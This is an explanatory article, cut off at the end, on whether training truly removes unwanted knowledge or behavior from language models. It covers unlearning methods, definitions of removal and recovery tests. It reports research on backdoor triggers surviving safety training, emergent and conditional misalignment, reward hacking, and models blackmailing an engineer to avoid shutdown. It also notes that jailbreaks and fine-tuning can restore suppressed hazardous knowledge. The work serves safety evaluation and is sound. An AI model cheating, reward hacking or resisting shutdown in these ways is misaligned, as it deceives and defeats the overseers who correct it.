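# Testing whether trained-away AI behavior is gone: recovery through fine-tuning, relearning and new elicitation

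## What it means for a trained-away behavior to return

Developers often train a language model further to remove behavior or knowledge they don't want it to have. A recovery test tries to bring the behavior or knowledge back, to learn whether the extra training removed it or only stopped it from showing. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by picking whatever wrong answer a hint in the prompt pointed to. Training it on honest solutions reduced the cheating from 70.3% to 5.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Training it on another 2,000 examples of cheating then raised the rate to 35.5%. In a separate run, training on 6,000 reasoning exercises unrelated to cheating raised it from 5.9% to 11.1%.

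### How developers put a behavior in and take it out

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the function computes. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Most of the knowledge stored in the weights comes from this stage.

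Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a comparatively small set of chosen examples. He and colleagues corrected their cheating model with 1,000 questions that still carried a misleading hint, each followed by sound reasoning and the right answer. Reinforcement learning needs no worked answers. The model produces its own attempts, a rule or a judge scores them, and training shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. He and colleagues tried this instead of fine-tuning, with four attempts per question. They rewarded the right answer and penalized the one the hint suggested, and cheating fell to 6.6%. Safety training means using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, stay honest and so on.

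Developers who train a model do not write facts or habits into known places in the weights, or delete them from there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, observe that people specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns. A developer who has trained a behavior away therefore knows only that the outputs changed on the questions that were tested, not what the weights still hold.

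Unlearning is training or editing meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The developer assembles a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep, then lowers the model's performance on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set. If the target is knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the forget set might be specialist papers on them, and the retain set might be ordinary biology plus a good deal of general text. Dozens of methods exist, and three appear often in experiments on recovery.

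Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and can reduce the model's general competence along with the target behavior. He et al. used it to cut cheating to 0.6% on Qwen3-4B, a small model, but the model then got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right. It rarely cheated because its output had become incoherent and seldom contained an answer.

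Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO uses only the worse answer, which here is the forget-set text. Its first updates are as strong as those of gradient ascent, but they shrink as the model's probability for the text drops below the original model's, which makes collapse less likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the prompt and the next word. At one chosen layer, training pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a fixed random direction and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested RMU on Llama-3.1-8B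 with a benchmark of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. RMU left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged, but multiplied it by about 100 on permitted text from the same two fields and by about 10,000 on the hazardous text.

That is a dramatic change in output. But a model that produces gibberish when the subject is pathogens is not necessarily ignorant of pathogens.

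### Suppression and removal

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, put the problem in terms of a network that reads handwritten digits. Suppose its owner wants it to forget the digit 9, and does so by deleting the output for 9, so that the network can only answer 0 to 8. Every 9 now gets a wrong answer. Everything the network had learned about spotting a 9 may still be in the weights, and whoever restores the output gets it back. This is suppression: a change that stops a behavior or piece of knowledge from showing while leaving in the model much of what produced it. Removal is a change after which the model is, in the respect tested, like one that never acquired the thing at all. (Turning that into a definition one can test takes some work, which comes in the next section.)

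A model can behave like one that never acquired a behavior and still show that behavior some of the time. Golatkar and colleagues also tried to make a network that recognizes ten celebrities forget 100 photographs of one of them. A network that had never seen those photographs got only 15.3% of them wrong, since it had learned the face from other pictures. A network that got all 100 wrong would behave less like the one that had never seen them, and its errors would reveal that someone had tampered with it.

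The cheating model shows why this comparison matters. Before anyone taught it to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, already followed the misleading hints 26.1% of the time. The corrected model, at 5.9%, therefore followed them much less often than the original. The rebound to 35.5% took 2,000 examples, about as many as the team had used to plant the cheating, and those had raised the original model's rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. On that rough comparison, the corrected model was harder to corrupt than the original, which makes the rebound less damning. The rise to 11.1% after training on unrelated exercises is in one way more telling, since those exercises contained no cheating to learn from, though the model may simply have been drifting back toward its original 26.1% and not toward the planted habit. Either way, training that nobody meant as an attack slightly weakened the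 correction.

It also matters whether the developer is trying to train away a fact, an ability or a disposition. A fact, such as somebody's date of birth, is the simplest. An ability, such as writing working attack software, rests on many facts and procedures, a lot of which the model needs for legitimate work. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, as distinct from the ability to act that way. Cheating from hints is a disposition, because any model that can read a hint can follow it, both before and after the correction, and the correction could only change how often it does.

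The evidence needed to show that a trained-away behavior remains depends on whether it is knowledge, a tendency or an ability. If an unlearned model states an obscure date of birth more reliably than guessing would allow, and nobody has supplied the date to it, the model still has that knowledge. If a model has been corrected for following hints, showing that it *can* still follow one doesn't show that the correction failed, because no one claimed the model had lost that ability. The tester has to show that the model still tends to follow hints in circumstances that matter. Abilities are harder to judge because a model may quickly rebuild one from knowledge that the developer deliberately left in place, and it is not obvious whether that counts as a failure of removal.

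Ataee and Triantafillou draw a related distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning", which removes a broader concept or behavior. They consider a popular benchmark built on invented biographies closer to untraining, and the benchmark on hazardous biology and hacking an unlearning problem. Much of the literature calls both "unlearning", so readers should check which one the experimenters attempted.

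### Three families of recovery test

Recovery tests differ most in what the tester changes. Some involve no further training. The tester rewords the question, puts it in another context, adds worked examples to the prompt, or alters the activations while the model runs. The weights stay as the developer left them, or nearly so. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work in which quantization, the routine rounding of weights to save memory, restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. Anything recovered by such a test was already in the model or in the prompt, so a success is fairly easy to interpret, but a failure is much harder to interpret because no one can try every prompt.

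Relearning is fine-tuning an unlearned model to see whether the lost knowledge returns. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the tester may be teaching the model the knowledge again instead of uncovering it, so the more careful experiments train on some of the lost material and test the model on the rest. The training text need not come from the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou list routes to recovery that include fine-tuning on harmless data, on facts similar to the lost ones or on the retain set, and, in one case, fine-tuning for a single step.

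Fine-tuning can also test whether a trained-away behavior is gone. The weights change, as in a relearning test, but the tester counts how often the model acts in the old way instead of how many questions it answers correctly about a lost subject. He and colleagues ran both of the usual versions on their cheating model. One used examples of the bad behavior, which is the harshest reasonable test and the one most open to the objection that it teaches the behavior again. The other used ordinary reasoning data, which is closer to what happens to models in practice.

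### Relearning time as a measure of memory

People measured what remains of earlier learning by how fast it comes back long before computers existed. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus described a person who learns a poem by heart and half a year later cannot recall it, however hard they try. Relearning the poem takes that person less time than learning it the first time did, and less time than learning a similar poem of the same length would take now. The comparison with a new poem is an early version of what a modern tester would call a never-trained reference, a comparison model that never saw the material and goes through the same recovery test.

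He then measured the effect on himself. He would learn lists of 13 nonsense syllables, normally eight lists at a sitting, until he could recite each twice without error, and relearn them to the same standard after a delay. The savings score is

savings = (time to learn first − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn first

with the time spent on reciting taken out of the divisor. After about 20 minutes, eight lists that had first cost him 1,081 seconds on average cost 498 seconds to relearn, a saving of 58.2%. After a day the saving was 33.7%, and after 31 days it was still 21.1%. Relearning thus gave him a graded measure where recall gives only a yes or a no. All of this comes from one man and one kind of list, but the measure has held up. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that the score does not depend on how strongly the learner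 encoded the material to begin with, or on how long the learning and relearning took.

Researchers applied savings to neural networks in the 1980s, in the debate about catastrophic interference, the tendency of a network to lose one task almost completely when it learns another. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) recounts that savings helped to qualify those early results, because a network that gives wrong answers on the old task can still relearn it faster. The paper finds the same effect in a small modern language model, where restoring a partly forgotten fact took roughly 18% fewer training updates than teaching a new one.

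Golatkar and colleagues used the measure to test deliberate unlearning. They counted how many passes through the forgotten images a network needed before its loss on them fell to a fixed threshold. When they used gradient ascent to make a network forget an entire class of images, it got all of those images wrong and made no errors on the training images it was meant to remember. Both error rates matched those of a network that had never seen the class, but the network relearned the class very quickly. Their own method adds noise to the weights that matter mainly for the forgotten images. It made relearning slower, closer to the speed of a network that had never seen the class, but caused errors on about 3% of the images to be remembered.

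These were small image classifiers, so training another one from scratch without the forget set took little compute. Doing the same for a large language model is generally impractical. Much of the difficulty in later work comes from having to find a substitute for the retrained model as a point of comparison.

### Who needs the answer

A developer who has fixed a fault wants to know whether the fix will last. Models go through several stages of training before release, and He and colleagues point out that unwanted behavior can emerge or return at any of them. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% under unrelated training may matter more to this developer than the jump to 35.5%, because the model will go through more unrelated training. Suppressing the behavior could be good enough if the suppression survives that training.

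Fine-tuning is a greater concern when a model's weights are open, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Users routinely fine-tune such models for their own purposes, mostly without thinking about the safeguards, and a few will deliberately try to remove them. The developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. A claim that the model "does not know" something dangerous therefore has to remain true after training that the developer neither chose nor sees.

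What an outside evaluator can test depends on their access to the model. Golatkar and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only a model's outputs from one who also has its weights, and the same distinction applies to evaluators. An evaluator who sees only outputs can do little more than vary the prompts, while one who has the weights, or can use a fine-tuning service run by the developer, can also run relearning tests. These tests still need a baseline, such as the model before the fix or a model that never had the fault, and often only the developer can provide one.

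## Deciding what would count as removal

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean (a token is a word or part of one), and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then tried to remove the first model's Korean by adjusting it until its word probabilities, on both English and Korean text, almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. Its outputs then showed almost no sign of the Korean training. But when the team fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the model previously trained on Korean learned it much faster. They got the same result with models that had learned multiplication and division.

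Whether the model had lost its Korean depends on what removal means. Its outputs matched those of a model that never learned the language, but it relearned Korean faster than that model did. A tester who chooses a definition only after seeing the results can report whichever answer they like. Researchers use at least four definitions, and each needs its own test.

### Clean outputs on ordinary questions

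The weakest standard concerns only what the model answers when people ask about the subject in the usual way. A model passes if

accuracy on questions about the forget set ≈ accuracy from guessing

which is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. For free-text answers, testers often use ROUGE, a score for how much of its wording an answer shares with the correct one, and count a low score as forgetting. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", found that measures of this kind are the most common sign of success in recent evaluations.

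They object that a lower score isn't always a better one. Like the network that had never seen the celebrity's photographs, a model retrained without the material would still get some answers right. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero but may still know all the material. TOFU, the benchmark of invented biographies, therefore includes a retrained model for comparison. The tester measures how strongly the retrained model and the model being tested each favor right answers over wrong ones, then checks whether the two sets of scores could have come from the same distribution. Several later studies used TOFU but dropped the retrained model and counted wrong answers as forgetting. WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, doesn't include a retrained model.

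Many products filter a model's output, so a clean response may be due to the filter rather than the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore separates claims about a model from claims about the whole system. An evaluator who tests through a chat product can support only claims about the system.

Still, this standard is sometimes the right one. A developer worried that ordinary users will come across someone's private details mainly needs to know how often that happens in ordinary use.

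### No information in the weights

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a much stricter standard. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training data gave that year, the original model's weights would be different. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably between the two cases. They may still differ because training involves randomness, but nobody could use the difference to work out the year.

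Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the amount by which learning one uncertain quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If both years were equally likely beforehand, the weights can hold at most one bit of information about the answer. A model can fail this standard by being reliably wrong. If a developer trains it to always answer 1949, its accuracy on the question is zero. But it answers 1949 only because the truth is 1948, and in the imagined world, where the truth is 1949, it would answer 1948. Anyone who knows how the developer trained the model can work out the right year from its answer, so the weights still hold the full bit.

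Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, because there is only one world to train in. Deeb and Roger estimate it by fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the lost facts and testing it on others that nobody could guess from the first set. High accuracy on the test facts means that the weights still held the information. Accuracy near chance means that they probably didn't, but a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that exposing some wouldn't expose the rest. The definition also covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, since no unlearning method could be expected to stop a model from using general knowledge to rule out that the WHO is a million years old.

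Other researchers apply the same idea to hidden states, the activations a model computes on the way to an answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that training can make a model's last stage, which turns hidden states into words, insensitive to a fact that the hidden states still carry. The digit-reading network with its output for 9 deleted is an extreme case. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares hidden states before and after unlearning. It separates information found only in the original model from information both models share, and counts the shared information as residual knowledge.

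If a fact can be found in a model's hidden states, it has not been removed, but failing to find it there is much weaker evidence that it has been. Deeb and Roger point out that probes, simple classifiers used to read facts from the hidden states, do badly on models treated with RMU, yet jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, still elicit the hazardous answers. A large internal change doesn't prove removal either. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how far unlearning shifts the weights' sensitivity to a subject, and they treat a large shift only as evidence that the model has changed.

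### Equivalence to a model retrained without the material

The oldest formal standard uses retraining as its reference. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training data and F the forget set. The ideal is A(D∖F), the model that A produces from everything except F. Since a random starting point and a random order of examples give slightly different weights on every run, the comparison has to be between two distributions of models. Exact unlearning means that the two are identical. The usual approximate version allows a little slack. For every set R of possible models,

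Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

This standard is precise, but it is nearly useless as a direct test of a large language model. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls such certificates impractical for these models, given how developers train them. Testers compare outputs instead, which Yoon and colleagues accept as a legitimate version of the standard as long as the comparison is with a retrained model. Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment shows how much this comparison can miss. Their model passed it about as well as any model could, but its weights still gave it a head start in learning Korean.

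Even comparing outputs needs some care. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that two models trained on the same data can answer the same prompt quite differently. A tester with only one retrained model cannot tell how much of a difference in outputs is due to chance.

### A recovery cost no lower than the cost of first learning

Ebbinghaus's savings score suggests the remaining standard: a model has lost something if getting it back is no cheaper than learning it for the first time. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, state it as a comparison. Fine-tune the unlearned model and a retrained one in the same way, on the retain set plus a few forget-set examples, then test both on the rest of the forget set. The unlearned model passes if

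accuracy of unlearned model after relearning ≤ accuracy of retrained model after the same relearning

An older version compares times instead of accuracies. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which is the time the unlearned model takes to return to within a small margin of the original accuracy, divided by the time the retrained model takes. A value near 1 is good, and a value well below 1 means information remains.

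Both versions depend on where the tester stops the clock. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the whole course of relearning:

delay = sum over steps 0 to K of (error at that step − lowest error reachable)

The sum is large when a model starts badly and improves slowly. Two models can have the same accuracy just after unlearning but very different sums, because one model's weights make the material easier to learn.

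Tran and Woo treat a longer delay in relearning as always better, which seems right for security but wrong for removal. A model can't lose more than all of the material, so if it relearns more slowly than a model that never saw it, something is probably interfering with the training. Deeb and Roger warn that some methods are built to do this. *UNO* (2025) reports an example of such slow relearning in image generators, where every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained model on handwritten digits, though every one recovered more on photographs of faces. Slow relearning may satisfy a developer who releases open weights, whatever the cause, but a developer who says the model is ignorant of the material should want it to relearn at the same speed as a model that never saw it.

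A fair test of relearning speed compares how fast the unlearned model relearns virology with how fast a reference model learns it for the first time. The reference should never have been trained on virology but should have everything the unlearned model was supposed to keep, because a network that knows nothing will take far longer to learn virology than one that already knows biology.

### Untraining and unlearning

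Two of these standards refer to a model that never saw "the material", which could mean only the examples in the forget set or every example of the concept or behavior they illustrate. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls removing the influence of the first untraining and of the second unlearning. If S is the forget set and S_full is every example of the concept or behavior in the training data, untraining aims for the model A(D∖S) and unlearning aims for A(D∖S_full).

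A model that recognizes shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model behaves as if it had been retrained without those three examples. It still recognizes the two circles, because the remaining data includes plenty of others, but it gets the star wrong, because stars were rare. Perfect unlearning would leave it unable to recognize any circles or stars.

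If a forget set contains only examples that the model never memorized individually, the right way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged, because it already behaves like one that never saw them. The unchanged model meets the retraining standard, but it fails the output standard completely because it still answers every question about the forget set correctly. The Korean model met the output standard but failed the retraining standard.

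The choice affects which tests make sense. A membership inference attack tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. This suits a claim of untraining, such as a company's claim that it has deleted a customer's records. It provides little evidence that dangerous knowledge is gone, because a model with no detectable trace of the forget set may still have learned the subject from other sources. The choice also affects which removal methods are suitable. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only part of the corruption.

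For most large models, the people doing the unlearning cannot obtain S_full, because they neither control the training data nor know which examples taught the model what. Some abilities have no natural S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection in images as an example, and leave such abilities outside their definition. The terminology is also unsettled, as Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining.

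### Concepts a model can work out from what it keeps

Bogen and colleagues argue that even a developer with the full training data and unlimited computing power wouldn't know what to delete for many concepts. The developer can remove data that is dangerous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But a model can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry. If the developer deletes only the formulas, the model can still derive them, and removing high school chemistry as well would be absurd for a model that people want to use.

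Their other example is Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything connected with him would mean removing comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue. They also cite a real case, the image generator CommonCanvas, which was trained only on images under Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the generator can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse.

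The same problem arises with facts, because one fact can entail another. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. That is a decision about what the model is for, so no measurement can answer it.

There is no clear point at which a concept is gone if the model can infer it from what remains, so the tester has to choose a threshold. It makes sense to base that threshold on the reference model. If the developer means to keep school chemistry, the reference model should have that knowledge too, and whatever it can derive doesn't count against the unlearned model. The developer can then claim only that the unlearned model has no more knowledge of a toxin than a chemistry student could derive, not that it has none. The tester also has to discount anything the prompt supplies,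 since a user can paste the missing material back in and the model may reason about it as well as before.

### Masked and lost dispositions

Researchers devised these standards mainly for knowledge, and the standards fit dispositions, such as a tendency to cheat, less well. Zero mutual information has no obvious counterpart, because a tendency is not an answer someone could guess. The output standard easily becomes a rate of cheating under ordinary conditions, and it is just as easy to compare the model with one that was never taught to cheat.

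The amount of training needed to recover a behavior needs more cautious interpretation. Developers can train a capable model into almost any behavior, including behavior it has rarely or never shown. The corrected model in He and colleagues' study cheated again after fine-tuning on cheating, but that alone can't show that a disposition to cheat survived the correction, because a model without one might have learned to cheat just as readily.

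The philosophical distinction between masking a disposition and destroying it helps here. On a simple account, a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in those circumstances, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) describes well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, but it still seems fragile. The packing masks the disposition, whereas melting the glass down would destroy it. In another counterexample, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live the moment a conductor touches it, so the wire carries a current when tested even though it was dead until the test began.

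A new prompt tests the same model in a different situation. If the old behavior appears, and the prompt didn't ask for it, the model was already disposed to behave that way in that situation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the tester then observes a different model. If the old behavior appears after fine-tuning, the training may have removed something that was suppressing the disposition, or it may have created the disposition, and the behavior looks the same in both cases.

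Contrary to the usual view, some philosophers hold that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. A tester doesn't need to settle that dispute, but should likewise include the conditions in the claim. For example, a model may have stopped following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions but still follow them elsewhere, so the claim about multiple-choice questions and the general claim need different tests.

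| Standard | Test that fits it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean outputs on ordinary questions | Ask questions, or count instances of the behavior, under normal conditions | Whether other prompts or further training would bring it back |
| No information in the weights | Fine-tune on some lost facts and test on others that nobody could guess from them | Facts hidden separately from one another; anything the model can infer; dispositions |
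| Equivalence to a retrained model | Compare outputs with those of several models retrained without the material | Differences in the weights that outputs don't reveal; knowledge the retrained models have too |
| Recovery no cheaper than first learning | Give the model and a never-trained reference the same fine-tuning, and compare their progress | Other training recipes; whether slow recovery means absence or only an obstacle to training |

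## Testing without further training: new prompts, contexts and internal changes

A new prompt leaves the weights alone, so the tester mainly has to rule out that the prompt itself supplied whatever came back. A prompt can contain the fact, narrow the choice until a guess is likely to succeed, or ask outright for the very behavior under test. Grading adds another source of error, since most experimenters have a second language model mark the answers. The best safeguard is to give the same prompts, with the same grading, to a clean model, meaning one that never had the fault or never saw the material:

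evidence that something remains = rate in the treated model − rate in the clean model

### Cues from the training data

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies. The first two are mixing the bad examples with harmless ones and training the model on harmless examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behavior seem requested or acceptable, in the hope that the model won't behave that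 way when the instruction is absent.

All three mostly worked on the usual test, eight open questions on topics such as boredom, quick money and ruling the world. When the team changed the prompts to resemble the bad training examples, misaligned answers came back. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehavior that appears only when the prompt resembles the context in which the model learned it.

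In their cleanest design, they generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with something dangerous in it (crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, for example), and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. Poisonous fish dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each training set. The team then asked each of the eight questions in an ordinary version and in a version about fish or the sea. After training on the 20% mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these two questions. A mention of fishing gives a model no reason to recommend something harmful, so the prompt is very unlikely to be the source of the misbehavior. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, which gave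 some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions too, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

The team also trained models on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. In every mix with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The team then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. GPT-4o's rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the training mix and 25.0% with 90%, so reducing the share of insecure code hardly helped. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% and 43.3% on the same two mixes, against less than 2.1% without the coding prompt. These rates are averages, and on some questions misaligned answers were most frequent at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as the share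 rose.

A developer who discovered the fault would probably train the model on harmless examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. That is about ten answers in 2,400, since the team asked eight questions 100 times each in three training runs, though they stress that it is ten times the rate without the prompt. After the harmless training, this prompt produced far fewer misaligned answers than it did after mixing, though renewed fine-tuning might bring back more.

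### Inoculation prompts and role-play

If a model plays a villain when a tester asks it to, that shows only that it can act the part. This objection is hard to avoid when testing models trained with inoculation prompting, because the obvious cue to try is the training instruction itself, which often asks for the bad behavior.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that described the assistant as evil. Misaligned answers under the same prompt would prove little, so the team also tried harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to seek the truth. The model gave misaligned answers under these too. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not, so the prompts alone can't have caused the misaligned answers.

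Milder wording during training reduced misbehavior but didn't always eliminate it. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, with requests explaining that it was for teaching, and had found no broad misbehavior. When Dubiński and colleagues put the eight questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero, as did GPT-4o trained on the teaching data, at 0.3%. Testers therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, even when the same company made both.

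Another experiment mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, all 90 of which shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a later question in that format asked for the model's name, models trained on this data claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with an instruction to take on an unexpected character in role-play largely stopped this in nine of ten training runs. When the team put the instruction back, nearly every answer made the claim. The instruction invites role-play but doesn't specify a character, so the choice of Hitler came from training. An instruction *never* to take on unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, which can't be explained as the model doing what it was told.

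However, the results varied widely between training runs. Under one harmless prompt about role-play, some inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. The same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation can't be the whole cause. When the team worded the inoculation instruction differently, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that instruction.

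Inoculation left less misalignment when the model had written its own training examples. In a further test, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. With the instruction in place, 21.6% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. The original GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers under the same instruction. Role-play is a poor explanation for the misaligned answers, since an assistant following the instruction would have answered the eight questions truthfully and helpfully.

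### Fixes that held only where developers tested them

The worry that safety training might miss behavior that depends on a trigger predates this work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a chosen trigger appeared in the prompt. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the triggered behavior persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train against it. Unlike Hubinger's team, a developer whose model picks up a trigger by accident doesn't know what to look for.

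MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) and had become more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then brought misalignment to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out a task. This condition is broad enough that a tester could find it just by trying the other main way people use the model.

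Training on cases that resemble the test makes the problem worse, because the test then stops being informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier Claude models had sometimes taken extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

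Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the score on the original test about as much as the other fix did. The resulting model did better on an audit, and this difference showed up only because the audit was unlike the training data.

The role-play objection also applies to fictional dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model continues the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and behaves as AIs usually do in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. But it still misbehaved quite often under its own name, and a model that can use tools does the same damage whether or not it is continuing a story. Role-play mainly limits the finding to situations that read like fiction, and the tester would need more realistic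 ones to make a broader claim.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding harmless data can even create a hidden condition that the bad data alone did not. In their simplest example, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only those lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Their explanation is that training can't separate the effects of the name and the task if every example contains both, and that adding examples of the same task without the name makes this possible.

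The same thing happened with reward hacking. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of reward hacking under an inoculation prompt. With those examples alone, it gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, compared with about 7% for the untrained model. When harmless examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate under the prompt was 15.7%, so training accounts for roughly nine of those points. The rate under a normal assistant prompt did not change. A developer therefore can't clear a suspect set of examples by training on it alone and finding no increase in misaligned answers.

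Most of these teams knew which cue to try because they had built the training data. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester without the data would guess it. A developer can at least go through the training data and write test prompts that copy its formats, subjects and standing instructions. An outside evaluator can only widen the range of situations, and a clean result then covers those situations and no others. (A model that hid an ability on purpose would be harder still to catch.)

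### Reworded and strategic questions

In tests for knowledge, the main worry is that a model may answer correctly by luck. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, shows how much this matters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on TOFU's biographies of 200 invented authors, then used four methods, including NPO and RMU, to make it forget two of those authors. On TOFU's usual comparison with a retrained model, three of the four methods scored above 0.9 out of 1.

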